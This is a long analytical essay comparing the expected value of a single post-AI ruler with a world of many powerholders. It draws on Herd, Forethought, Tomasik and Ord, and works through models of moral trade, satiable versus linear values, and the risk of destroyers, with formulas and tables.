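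A dictator's death used to limit such errors, but AI systems could keep enforcing his values afterward. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Many Roman slave owners were probably basically good in Herd's sense.

### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Herd expects that most people, if they ruled alone and reflected honestly for centuries, would arrive at what he calls roughly libertarian utilitarianism, a concern for everyone's welfare and freedom, with a generous share of resources kept for the ruler's own projects. He attributes this to human drives and logic, and does not claim that it is an objective moral truth.

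MacAskill thinks a dictator would probably not hold the best moral views, and would have nobody left to trade with. He also expects moral progress to suffer, because people would no longer have to defend their views against each other in public. Moral progress might suffer in a divided world too, if AI learns to persuade people more effectively than argument does. In Forethought's essay on convergence, he and Moorhouse also give reasons to doubt that reflection would bring different people to the same view.

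People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any goal, so the agreement is little evidence about ultimate aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advice lets people reflect further. It corrects factual errors and bad logic, which cause a good deal of present disagreement, but people who start with different views can diverge without making any mistake.

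Even people who reach the same moral theory may want different futures. Two classical utilitarians, who both think that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for two people to answer these questions the same way if no moral facts settle them. People must also choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give first intuitions, which inconsistencies to remove, and how far to move from their starting views.

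If moral facts exist, people who reflect are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but this may not help enough. The correct view might seem alien to most people, who might refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying a partner a birthday present, who may suspect that after ages of ethical reflection they would no longer think their partner's interests mattered more than a stranger's. Most people would still buy the present. A ruler may likewise ignore the advice of his more reflective self.

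These doubts affect h much more than g. Herd's ruler could stop war, cure disease and leave everyone free, so that nearly all his subjects were glad to have him, and still never agree with the evaluator about what to do with the other galaxies.

Herd's rule of thumb, that a ruler should have more empathy than sadism, has the same limitation. If a ruler can be generous without giving up anything he wants, a little goodwill is enough to make him treat people well, but not to make him devote most of what he owns to them. Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Forethought considers an economic version of this argument, in which selfish wants tend to run out as wealth grows, so even someone with a weak wish to do good might eventually spend nearly all further wealth on it. But some selfish wants never run out, such as a desire to collect galaxies or to have ever more shrines to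 oneself or copies of oneself living in bliss.

Billionaires' giving so far offers little support for the hopeful version. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, and billionaires, unlike a single ruler, have competitors. But the 6% is one of the few observed figures that bear on h.

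### Herd's estimates in the basic model

Herd's numbers fit the basic model if the very bad outcome replaces the ordinary ruler. He gives that outcome a probability of 1–10%, so g is between 0.90 and 0.99, with a midpoint of about 0.95. He does not say how bad "very bad" is. Setting l at −1 makes it as far below extinction in value as the best feasible future is above it.

"Good" is harder to translate. Herd calls a future good if its inhabitants and many thoughtful people alive today would approve of it. He accepts that a future in which a large portion of resources, but not all, goes to goods that nearly everyone wants might count as a moral tragedy next to the best one. An evaluator whose values a modest amount of resources can nearly fulfil might score such a future at 0.9. Then

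s = 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.81

Someone who values resources linearly, and expects the ruler to spend about as generously as billionaires do, might put the same future at 0.05. Then

s = 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0

Both readings use Herd's probabilities. On the first, a single ruler is better than a multipolar world with a breadth value of 0.5, even if the powers in that world never fight. On the second, a single ruler's expected value is about the same as that of an empty universe, so the multipolar world is better unless conflict destroys almost everything.

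The table gives s across his whole range, with l at −1 throughout.

| Chance of a good ruler (g) | h = 0.05 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

If the rival powers' future is again worth 0.4, the single ruler is better everywhere in the two right-hand columns and worse everywhere in the other two. This result holds across Herd's whole probability range. With g at 0.95, the break-even h is 0.47, and it stays between 0.41 and 0.56 over that range.

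An evaluator with linear values most needs a figure for Herd's "substantial chance" of a near-optimal future. Suppose near-optimal futures score 0.9 and merely pleasant ones 0.05. For the ruler to match rivals worth 0.4, about half of good rulers would have to produce near-optimal futures. If only a third did, s would be about 0.27.

Linear evaluators may also expect little from a multipolar future. If it is worth only 0.075, the middle of Forethought's estimate for surviving futures, a good ruler has to realise about 0.13 to break even. That is still more than twice what a ruler who gave 6% to the right cause would achieve, because the one-in-twenty chance of a very bad future alone lowers the expected value by 0.05.

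How "good" is defined matters more than the probability of a good ruler only if Herd's range for that probability is roughly right, and cousin_it would not accept that range. At h = 0.9 and l = −1, the ruler matches rivals worth 0.4 when g is about 0.74, which means that people in the cruel one per cent are about thirty-five times as likely as others to win. Someone who thinks a very bad ruler is as likely as a good one gets an s of −0.05 and should prefer the rivals, however generously they define "good".

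The result also depends on valuing a sadist's future at −1. If the value were −10, the ruler's expected value would be about 0.36 even with g at 0.95 and h at 0.9, slightly below the rivals'. None of these figures includes the losses from gaining sole control, though Herd expects the transition could be rough.

### What would narrow the estimates

Nobody has measured g or h. Herd describes his numbers as guesses made after limited time on the subject, and says he found almost no other close analysis of it. Some parts of the disagreement could still be studied.

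To estimate g, psychologists could measure how common cruelty and lack of empathy are among the few people who might plausibly gain control, such as heads of government, generals and the executives of AI companies, compared with everyone else. That would replace the guess about selection with an estimate. Historians could compare how rulers treated their subjects before and after their last serious rival disappeared. Herd's theory predicts that on average the rulers became milder, and cousin_it's predicts that they became worse. Herd could still object that no ruler in the sample was safe from illness or assassination, but a strong pattern in either direction should shift his view somewhat.

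Researchers could test the part of the argument about advice with ordinary people and existing AI. They could let people choose between a candid adviser and a flattering one and switch at any time, then record which one people keep after several months and whether the candid one changes what they do. If most people switch to the flattering one when the candid advice becomes unwelcome, a ruler probably would too.

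The useful evidence about h concerns agreement. Researchers could ask people with different moral views to reflect at length, with AI help, on what to do with resources far beyond their own needs, and check whether their answers move closer together or further apart. They could also track whether people give away a larger share of their income as they become extremely rich. An evaluator with linear values would learn more from either study than from a better estimate of how many rulers are kind.

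## A ruler drawn at random, and what trade adds to breadth

Nobody has measured how good a sole ruler would be, so it is easier to begin with a ruler picked by lottery, where each group's chance of winning equals its share of the world's power. On average, this ruler is as good as the groups that would otherwise share the future. If value is also linear in resources and the groups never trade, having many groups with different values gives no advantage over having this ruler.

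### Why the lottery and the peaceful rivals tie

In the example of the ten powers, each holds a tenth of all resources, and an evaluator thinks that only the monks use theirs well. If the ten keep the peace and never trade, monasteries cover a tenth of the territory and the future is worth 0.1. If a lottery gives everything to one power, the future has a one in ten chance of being worth 1, with monasteries covering the whole territory, and a nine in ten chance of being worth 0. The expected value is again 0.1.

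To prove this in general, let pᵢ be group i's share of power, and vᵢ the value, by the evaluator's standard, of a future in which that group controls everything. Assume that value is linear in resources, so that a group with a share pᵢ of them creates value pᵢvᵢ. Assume that the groups do not trade, so each uses its own share for its own ends. Finally, assume that each group's chance of becoming sole ruler is pᵢ, the same as its share. Before any losses, the rivals' future is worth

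m = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The ruler's future is worth v₁ with probability p₁, v₂ with probability p₂ and so on, so its expected value is

s = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The p's are shares of resources in the first sum and probabilities in the second, but the sums are equal. Since λ* = 1 − s/m, the break-even loss is zero, and any loss to conflict makes the single ruler better. This holds however many groups there are, however unequal they are and however good each one is, as long as the sum is positive. The result assumes that taking power destroys none of the ruler's value. If the struggle for control destroys a share κ of that value, λ* rises from zero to κ.

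The equality at the centre of this proof already appears in Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), which imagines a race to build advanced AI between a group that wants to fill space with flourishing minds and a group that wants to fill it with paperclips. If a group is neutral about risk, it values a chance p of winning everything as much as a guaranteed share p. We can therefore treat each group as if it already owned a share of the universe equal to its chance of winning. A footnote adds that a paperclip maker with twice the power of a rival staple maker would not care whether they split everything two to one or fought at those odds. Tomasik used the equality to argue for compromise, because groups that in effect already own their shares can trade them. Without trade, the equality gives an outside evaluator no reason to prefer splitting to fighting.

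The lottery does change the spread of outcomes. In the example with the monks, the rivals' future is worth 0.1 for certain, while the ruler's has a standard deviation of 0.3. But the scale defines value by gambles, so a wide spread doesn't in itself make a future worth less. Anyone who much prefers the certain 0.1 has values that are not linear in resources.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises their essay on convergence for the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment, OscarD agreed that concentrated power is bad but suspected that they gave the wrong reason. They had argued that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. OscarD pointed out that a small random group is also more likely to contain an unusually high fraction of such people, so concentration only raises the variance. This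 lowers expected value if value rises less than proportionally with the share of power in good hands, for example if putting 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1%. MacAskill replied that this was the argument they had meant to make. Moorhouse agreed, and suggested that a larger number of powerful groups might help even people with linear values, since each would have more partners to trade with. He said he hadn't thought this through.

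Personal comforts can also break the tie in the ruler's favour. If every group, whatever its size, used 2% of all resources for its own comforts before doing anything the evaluator values, ten powers would use up 20% and a single ruler only 2%. The ruler's future would then be worth over a fifth more, even if the rivals never fought. This effect is negligible if personal comforts are tiny next to the resources of the cosmos, as they may well be.

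### Selection and trade in one formula

Write b for the value that both futures have in the proof. Two numbers describe how the real futures may depart from it. Selection, σ (sigma), is the expected value of the actual winner's future divided by b, so a winner no better than a random draw has σ = 1. The gain from trade, τ (tau), is the proportion by which trade raises the value of the rivals' future above b. Then s = σb and m = (1 + τ)b, and the break-even loss becomes

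λ* = 1 − σ/(1 + τ)

| Winner compared with a random draw (σ) | Gain from trade (τ) | Break-even loss (λ*) |
|---|---|---|
| as good (1) | none (0) | 0 |
| half as good (0.5) | none (0) | 0.5 |
| as good (1) | doubles the value (1) | 0.5 |
| half as good (0.5) | doubles the value (1) | 0.75 |

The break-even loss depends only on the ratio of σ to 1 + τ, so a winner half as good as a random draw has the same effect on it as trade that doubles the rivals' value. If both are present, the rivals can lose up to three-quarters of what they would have achieved and still do as well as the ruler. Many combinations give the λ* of 0.60 in the earlier example, such as a winner half as good as a random draw and trade that adds a quarter to the rivals' value.

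The formula also gives the gain from trade needed to justify accepting a known loss from conflict. If conflict removes a fifth of the rivals' value and the winner is as good as a random draw, trade has to add 25%. If conflict removes half, trade has to double the value.

σ is not a direct measure of how many bad people win. Take the earlier case in which one person in a hundred is cruel but one winner in ten is. If a cruel ruler's future is worth −1 and anyone else's 0.5, a random draw is worth 0.485, the actual winner is worth 0.35 and σ is about 0.72. Without trade, conflict would have to remove at least 28% of the rivals' value before the ruler came out ahead.

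The contest may give the strong a chance of winning larger than their share of power. Suppose the monks hold a tenth of all power, a single rival holds the rest, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power. The monks then win about 1.2% of the time, and σ is 0.12 for someone who values only monasteries and 1.1 for someone who values only what the rival does. So σ, like every other quantity here, depends on whose standard the evaluator uses.

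A movement's expected growth also matters. Tomasik compares a small movement with good prospects to a start-up, whose founders should not sell at today's price if they expect a better offer. Suppose a movement has 1% of power now and expects a 3% chance of winning a contest held decades later. If a peace settlement would freeze today's shares, its supporters should put σ at 3 and prefer to wait for the contest. If the movement could keep growing in peace, its share and its chance of winning would both be about 3%, and waiting for the contest would have no advantage.

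### How moral trade works

Ordinary trade depends on people having different tastes or goods. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that becomes possible because the parties hold different moral views. In his main example, Victoria, a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and Paul, who already gives 10% and sees no moral problem with meat, agrees to become a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets much more of what they think is important.

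Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Ord imagines Rebecca and Christopher, who plan to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns for gun rights and gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so both do better if they instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Suppose each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then expect the two opposed donations to have the same effect as a single $500 donation to her side. She should agree to the trade if a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to her campaign.

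Tomasik's main example applies such a deal to a contest for sole power. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. Under a compromise, the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with the insects that the ecologists care least about. They keep some members of every species and add robot animals and simulations. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as victory, both sides get 60 for certain. That corresponds to τ = 0.2 and a break-even loss of about 0.17. The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds, because if each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, both will refuse 60.

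When the sides are unequal, the weaker one usually gains more from trade in proportion to what it had. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, the welfarists' score rises from 20 to about 34 and the ecologists' from 80 to about 88. An evaluator who shares the welfarists' values should therefore put λ* at about 0.41, and one who shares the ecologists' values should put it at about 0.09.

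In Forethought's example of a cosmic trade, most people hold common-sense moral views and would be content with a splendid civilisation in one galaxy, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other accessible galaxy. If the minority has 1% of the power, it would control about 1% of the resources without trade and nearly all of them with it, so by its own standard τ is about 99 and λ* about 0.99. The trade changes almost nothing for the majority, which would have had more galaxies than it could use anyway. A random ruler would also share the majority's values 99 times in 100, so its λ* is only about 0.01.

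Groups might also value different things in the same galaxy. One might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants beautiful regions left alone. Some might want resources soon, while others might not mind waiting. A risk-neutral group could buy a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled from a cautious group glad to sell it. Investors also often trade because they disagree about the future, but Forethought expects this reason for trade to weaken because superintelligent advice would leave them with fewer disagreements.

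Ord identifies two kinds of trust that moral trade requires. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and she can ask him or check. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can guarantee and which even Paul may not know. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts enforceable and to let enormous numbers of AI delegates search for good deals, which would help more with checking than with knowing what someone would otherwise have done. This second problem may be smaller for trade in galaxies than for trade in diets, because it is fairly obvious what a group would do with a galaxy it kept.

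Distance also makes bargaining difficult. Tomasik notes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If delegates met at its centre, each round of negotiation would take around 110 million years, allowing perhaps 10,000 rounds in a trillion years. Nobody at the centre could easily check that a distant galaxy was keeping its promises. He therefore suggests that the parties make their bargains before anyone launches a spacecraft, either by dividing up the territory or by agreeing on one mixed programme to carry everywhere. For such a bargain to last, AI systems would have to keep the same goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve.

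Trade is certain to improve the future only by the standards of those who trade. Ord notes that a bargain can make things worse according to someone outside it, or according to a correct moral view that nobody holds. He thinks this is unlikely to be the usual result, since people's views probably cluster near the truth if there is one. Still, an evaluator whose values have no powerful supporters should not assume a large τ, because nobody would bargain for those values.

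### Why people with linear values may gain less

The trade over galaxies works because one party has little use for most of what it gives up. If everybody's values are linear and nobody cares where resources are or when they become available, that source of gains disappears, and the parties can gain from sharing resources only if one use serves both. Forethought calls views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

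Suppose such a mixed society achieves, per unit of resources, a fraction q₁ of the best possible result on the first view and q₂ on the second. If the parties instead divide a unit of resources between them, their fractions add up to 1. So the mixed use can make both better off only if q₁ + q₂ is greater than 1.

If a mixed society scores 0.9 on both views, two equal groups each get 0.9 from it instead of 0.5. A small minority can gain far more in proportion. Suppose the bliss group has 1% of the resources and gives all of it to the wisdom group, which in return runs a tenth of the combined territory as a mixed society. The wisdom group loses a tenth of the value of that territory, or 1% of the total, which the resources it received exactly offset. The bliss group gets 0.9 of a tenth, or 9% of attainable value, nine times what it started with. In practice the wisdom group would demand better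 terms. But if the mixed territory were only half as large, the bliss group would still get 4.5%.

If the mixed society scores only 0.4 on each view, the parties should split the resources. Forethought thinks this is the likelier situation for linear views. The best use of resources on each view is probably very specific, so anything designed to satisfy both would score poorly on each. Views that look alike may be especially hard to reconcile. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in the universe, but they worship different gods, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Either of them could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

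Tomasik is more hopeful because he expects linear groups to need different materials. The paperclip makers want planets with iron and carbon, and the group that runs happy minds on computers wants stars for energy. Suppose each gets 90% of its value from its preferred resource and 10% from the other. If they split both resources equally, each gets 0.5 of its maximum value. If one takes all the stars and the other all the planets, each gets 0.9, so τ is 0.8 and λ* is about 0.44. The size of such gains depends on whether a very advanced civilisation could easily turn one kind of resource into another, which nobody knows. If it could, stars and planets would be close substitutes and the gain would be small.

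Even without resource-compatible views, an evaluator with linear values could benefit from trade because other people's values are not linear. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1/N of people have altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, altruists make up about 10/N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If everyone else is satisfied with nearby resources, the people with linear preferences can divide up the rest, and the altruists' share of it is ten times their share of power. That gives τ = 9 and λ* = 0.90. Forethought says the factor of ten is uncertain. Superintelligent advice might convert many more people to linear views, and very rich people may have only linear wants left to fulfill.

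A generous ruler could wipe out this whole advantage. Suppose that nine groups in ten, weighted by power, have easily satisfied wants, and that a ruler from any of them would give the galaxies he doesn't need to the people with linear preferences, in proportion to their former power. Nine times out of ten, the altruists then get a share of the galaxies ten times their share of power. The other tenth of the time, a linear group rules, and the chance that it is altruistic is also ten times the altruists' share of power. The expected value is the same as under trade, so λ* is zero again. A satisfied ruler who left the galaxies empty, or gave them all to friends with the wrong values, would do much worse. Herd and cousin_it disagree about whether rulers would be generous enough.

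### When a small share is nearly enough

Someone with satiable values gains less and less from each further unit of resources. A convenient way to express this is

f(w) = wᵃ

Here w is the share of resources that people with the right values control, f(w) is the value of the future, and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 1 the function is linear. With a = 0.5, doubling the share raises the value by about 41%, and 1% of resources yields 10% of attainable value. The formula can also stand for gains from trade that help small holders most, which is how OscarD's comment uses the idea. An evaluator who uses it this way shouldn't also add τ.

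A random ruler has the right values with probability w and otherwise produces nothing, so s = w. Peaceful rivals produce wᵃ. If conflict removes a fraction λ of that value, the break-even condition is wᵃ(1 − λ) = w, which gives

λ* = 1 − w^(1−a)

For w = 0.01, this is 0.90 at a = 0.5 and 0.37 at a = 0.9. Even slight curvature makes a considerable difference when few people have the right values.

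If conflict instead destroys a fraction λ of everyone's holdings, people with the right values still have w(1 − λ) of the original total, and the future is worth (w(1 − λ))ᵃ. Setting this equal to w gives a break-even loss of 1 − w^((1−a)/a). For w = 0.01, that loss is 0.99 at a = 0.5 and 0.40 at a = 0.9.

| Share with the right values (w) | a = 0.5, loss of value | a = 0.5, loss of resources | a = 0.9, loss of value | a = 0.9, loss of resources |
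|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The thresholds for resources are higher because a satiable evaluator loses less than a proportional share of value when resources are destroyed. At a = 0.5, losing half of all resources removes only about 29% of the value. A chance of extinction, by contrast, counts in full as a loss of value.

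Extinction risk and wasted resources may each be tolerable alone but too large together. With w = 0.01 and a = 0.9, a 20% chance of extinction alone is well below its threshold of 37%, and a guaranteed waste of 25% of resources alone is well below its threshold of 40%. Together they leave the rivals' future worth about 0.0098, slightly less than the 0.01 expected from a random ruler.

Some wants have a definite limit. Tomasik describes an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself, with perhaps a few backups. She would almost certainly get this under a compromise that held, but she has almost no chance of it if she competes for sole control. He compares the compromise to insurance, which people buy because they prefer a sure, modest loss to a small chance of ruin. For such a person λ* is very close to 1, and rivals could destroy nearly all resources without affecting her if her small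 share survived.

A ruler drawn at random is worth more in expectation if he shares a little. Suppose w is 0.01 and a is 0.5, and that a ruler with the wrong values gives a tenth of all resources to the other groups in proportion to their former power. People with the right values would then get 0.1% of everything, which is worth about 0.03. The ruler's expected value rises from 0.01 to about 0.04, and λ* falls from 0.90 to 0.59. An evaluator who is easily satisfied should therefore care a great deal about whether a ruler would give away even a small share.

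Values can also have increasing returns to resources. Tomasik considers an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This agent prefers a 50% chance of all the matter in the accessible universe to a guaranteed half, because half the matter makes a brain only a quarter as valuable. If the agent were one of two equal rivals, picking one of them at random to rule would be worth twice as much to it as peace between them. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this kind of view very implausible, partly because anyone who held it would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

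People may be more satiable if they bargain early. Forethought observes that people who first want a few things with sharply diminishing returns, and then want ever more of something else, could get most of what they care about from an early bargain. Once they are very rich, only their desire for ever more of that other thing is left to bargain over. So the same people might gain a lot from a deal made before space settlement and little from one made afterwards.

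### When the evaluator is unsure which values are right

Many evaluators are unsure whether value is linear or satiable. Suppose people with the right values have 1% of power, the ruler is no better or worse than a random draw, linear groups gain nothing from trade, and conflict removes 20% of value. If value is linear, the ruler's future is worth 0.01 and the rivals' 0.008, so the ruler's is better by 0.002. If value is satiable and 1% of resources satisfies it completely, the rivals' future is worth 0.8 after losses and the ruler's is still worth 0.01, so the rivals' is better by 0.79.

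An evaluator who thinks the two views equally likely and averages these scores will strongly prefer the rivals. To prefer the ruler, the evaluator would have to be more than 99.7% sure of the linear view. But this relies on the arbitrary assumption that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on both views. The evaluator could instead assume that the common-sense utopia matters equally on both. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill give it 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the satiable one, one unit on the linear scale would then be worth 8,000 units on the satiable scale. The ruler's small advantage on the linear view would be worth 16 satiable units, outweighing the rivals' advantage of 0.79 on the satiable view.

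Moorhouse and MacAskill criticise the method of matching best and worst outcomes because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the accessible universe. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the accessible universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it absurd that someone using the method would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value just because there were more resources that the view considered valuable.

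One alternative they consider is to give each view the same typical spread of value across possible outcomes. Another is to compare views in pairs and match them on judgements they share. For example, the linear view and a view that limits how good things can get, but not how bad, treat harms in the same way, so one can match them on harms. Both methods make the difference between extinction and the best future larger on the linear view than on the satiable one. If anything, they think the linear view should have more influence on choices among futures that are better than extinction.

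Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention an argument against this. Someone who didn't yet know what the universe was like might want the linear view to count most in worlds where people could create far more value than in this one, perhaps infinitely more. The view would then have less influence in a modest world like ours. They call comparisons across moral views "very thorny" and draw no firm conclusion. Ord meets the same problem when he tries to add up the gains from moral trade. If one side's view implies that the world is 5% better and the other's that it is 50% better, he sees no clear way to weight the two figures and average them.

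Some evaluators can avoid the dispute. With a 20% loss, the linear view favours the ruler only if σ is greater than 0.8 × (1 + τ). If a group that rises to sole power is likely to be more than a fifth worse than a random draw, or if trade among linear groups adds more than a quarter, both views favour the rivals, so the weight given to each doesn't matter.

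## How many powerholders are best, and the risk of one destroyer

Trade can pass the distant galaxies to someone who would use them well, but only if such a person is among those with power. A small ruling group may include no such person, while a very large one may include someone who would destroy everything. *The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, 2026) uses several toy models to estimate the best number of *powerholders*, people with a real share of control over how the future's resources are used. It estimates between ten thousand and a million, provided that they differ from each other about as much as two random people alive today.

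### The chance of including a rare good actor

The main model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. *Rivals* want just as much space, but for something that cannot share it with those societies, such as untouched wilderness or endless copies of themselves. *Easygoers* would like a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and don't care much what happens beyond it.

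If all of them bid for galaxies at an auction, the easygoers push up prices nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap. The few bodhisattvas and rivals can therefore buy nearly all the distant ones. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals who have equal budgets, the future is worth B/(B + R) by the bodhisattvas' standard, which Forethought adopts as the correct one. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, the distant galaxies stay idle and the future is worth roughly zero.

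Forethought plots the result as a curve, and the formula behind it is short. Let p be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva, q the chance that they are a rival, and N the number of powerholders. Anyone who wants the distant galaxies is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q). So if at least one such person exists, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q), however many buyers there are. The chance that at least one exists is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. Before any losses, the future is therefore worth

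m = (p/(p + q)) · [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

With p and q both at 1 in 10,000, the bodhisattvas' expected share is 0.0001 for a single ruler, about 0.09 for a thousand powerholders, 0.43 for ten thousand and 0.50 for a million. Beyond a million, adding people only makes the bodhisattvas' actual share less likely to be far from a half.

A random single ruler is worth p, so the break-even loss is

λ* = 1 − (p + q)/[1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

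When N is large, λ* is 1 − (p + q), or 0.9998 at these rates. It depends on how many people want the distant galaxies, not on how many of them are bodhisattvas. If bodhisattvas were a thousand times rarer and rivals as common as before, value under one ruler and under many would fall in almost the same proportion, so λ* would barely change. If everybody wanted the distant galaxies, p + q would be 1 and λ* would be zero, so a random ruler would tie with rivals who don't trade.

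The single ruler does so badly here partly because the model leaves an easygoing ruler's distant galaxies empty, since he has no use for them and nobody to sell them to. If one easygoing ruler in five gave them to the people who wanted them, the single ruler's expected value would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and λ* would fall to 0.80.

The assumption of equal budgets matters little if wealth is unrelated to people's values. The expected share is still p/(p + q), because a rich buyer is then as likely as a poor one to be a bodhisattva. But if rivals are on average ten times as rich as bodhisattvas, the value for large N falls from 0.50 to about 0.09. A more doubtful assumption is that the other powerholders would let one idealist with a millionth of the world's wealth own billions of galaxies, since a suspicious majority might forbid it.

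### Guessing the rates

Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses. It puts the chance that a person is committed strongly enough to doing good with most of their resources at 0.1–50%. Given that commitment, it puts the chance that they reflect in the right way at 10–50%, and the chance that they also start from the right moral intuitions at 1–100%. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. The low end is very pessimistic, since it requires all three guesses to be at their lowest.

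Forethought calls this calculation very rough and warns that its results depend heavily on such guesses. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought* listing, the article was posted there on 14 April 2026 and had no comments by the end of August, so forum readers had offered no rival estimates.

An evaluator who cannot narrow the range has to average over it, which helps the single ruler. Suppose p is equally likely to fall in any tenfold band between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 (a log-uniform distribution), and q always equals p. Then p averages about 0.02, two hundred times the fixed rate of 1 in 10,000, because the few cases in which bodhisattvas are common account for most of the average.

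| Powerholders (N) | Value if p and q are 1 in 10,000 | Value if p and q are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each tenfold increase in N adds a little under 0.1 to the right-hand column, until the gains stop between a hundred thousand and a million. Forethought also expects logarithmic returns. With a million powerholders, λ* is 0.96. Losses must still be enormous before a single ruler is better, but this threshold is far less extreme than 0.9998.

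Forethought thinks rivals may be about as rare as bodhisattvas, because they share unusual traits. Both care about distant galaxies and remote times and can always use more resources. If rivals are much more common, the gains from adding people stop sooner. With one rival in a hundred people and one bodhisattva in ten thousand, a few hundred powerholders bring the future's value close to its maximum of about 0.01. With one rival in ten, the maximum is only about 0.001, and a few dedicated bodhisattvas no longer make much difference.

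Reflection, great wealth, or technology that lets people personally enjoy vast resources might also turn today's easygoers into rivals. The more people want the distant galaxies, the smaller λ* becomes.

### Adding destroyers

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them is a *destroyer*, someone who would ruin the future for everybody if they could. Forethought gives the example of "locusts", who value spreading through space as fast as possible and might start a race that wastes most of the resources there. A destroyer might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

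Let d be the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer, and suppose that a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. A good future now requires that there be no destroyers and at least one person who wants the distant galaxies, so its expected value is

(p/(p + q)) · [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

At first, each additional person mostly raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. Once there probably is one already, each additional person mostly raises the risk of a destroyer. The value peaks at approximately

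N* = ln(1 + (p + q)/d) / (p + q)

With p and q again at 1 in 10,000 and a destroyer rate of 1 in a million, the best N is about 26,500, which gives a value of 0.48. The value stays above the single ruler's 0.0001 until there are about 8.5 million powerholders. The table gives the corresponding figures for other destroyer rates.

| Destroyer rate (d) | Best number of powerholders | Value at that number | Number at which a single ruler is as good |
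|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | 85,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,200 | 0.41 | 850,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 26,500 | 0.48 | 8.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 38,000 | 0.50 | 85 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 49,500 | 0.50 | 850 million |

The best number of powerholders is not very sensitive to d, since making destroyers ten thousand times rarer raises it only ninefold. But the number at which a single ruler would do just as well rises roughly in proportion to the rarity of destroyers. If all eight billion people held power and any of them could destroy everything, destroyers would have to be rarer than about one in a billion for that world to be better than a single ruler.

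Forethought's "wild guess" is that d lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with every tenfold range equally likely. The chance of at least one destroyer is then about 9% with ten thousand powerholders, 56% with a million and 98% with a hundred million. Forethought concludes that adding powerholders helps up to about ten thousand and does harm beyond that.

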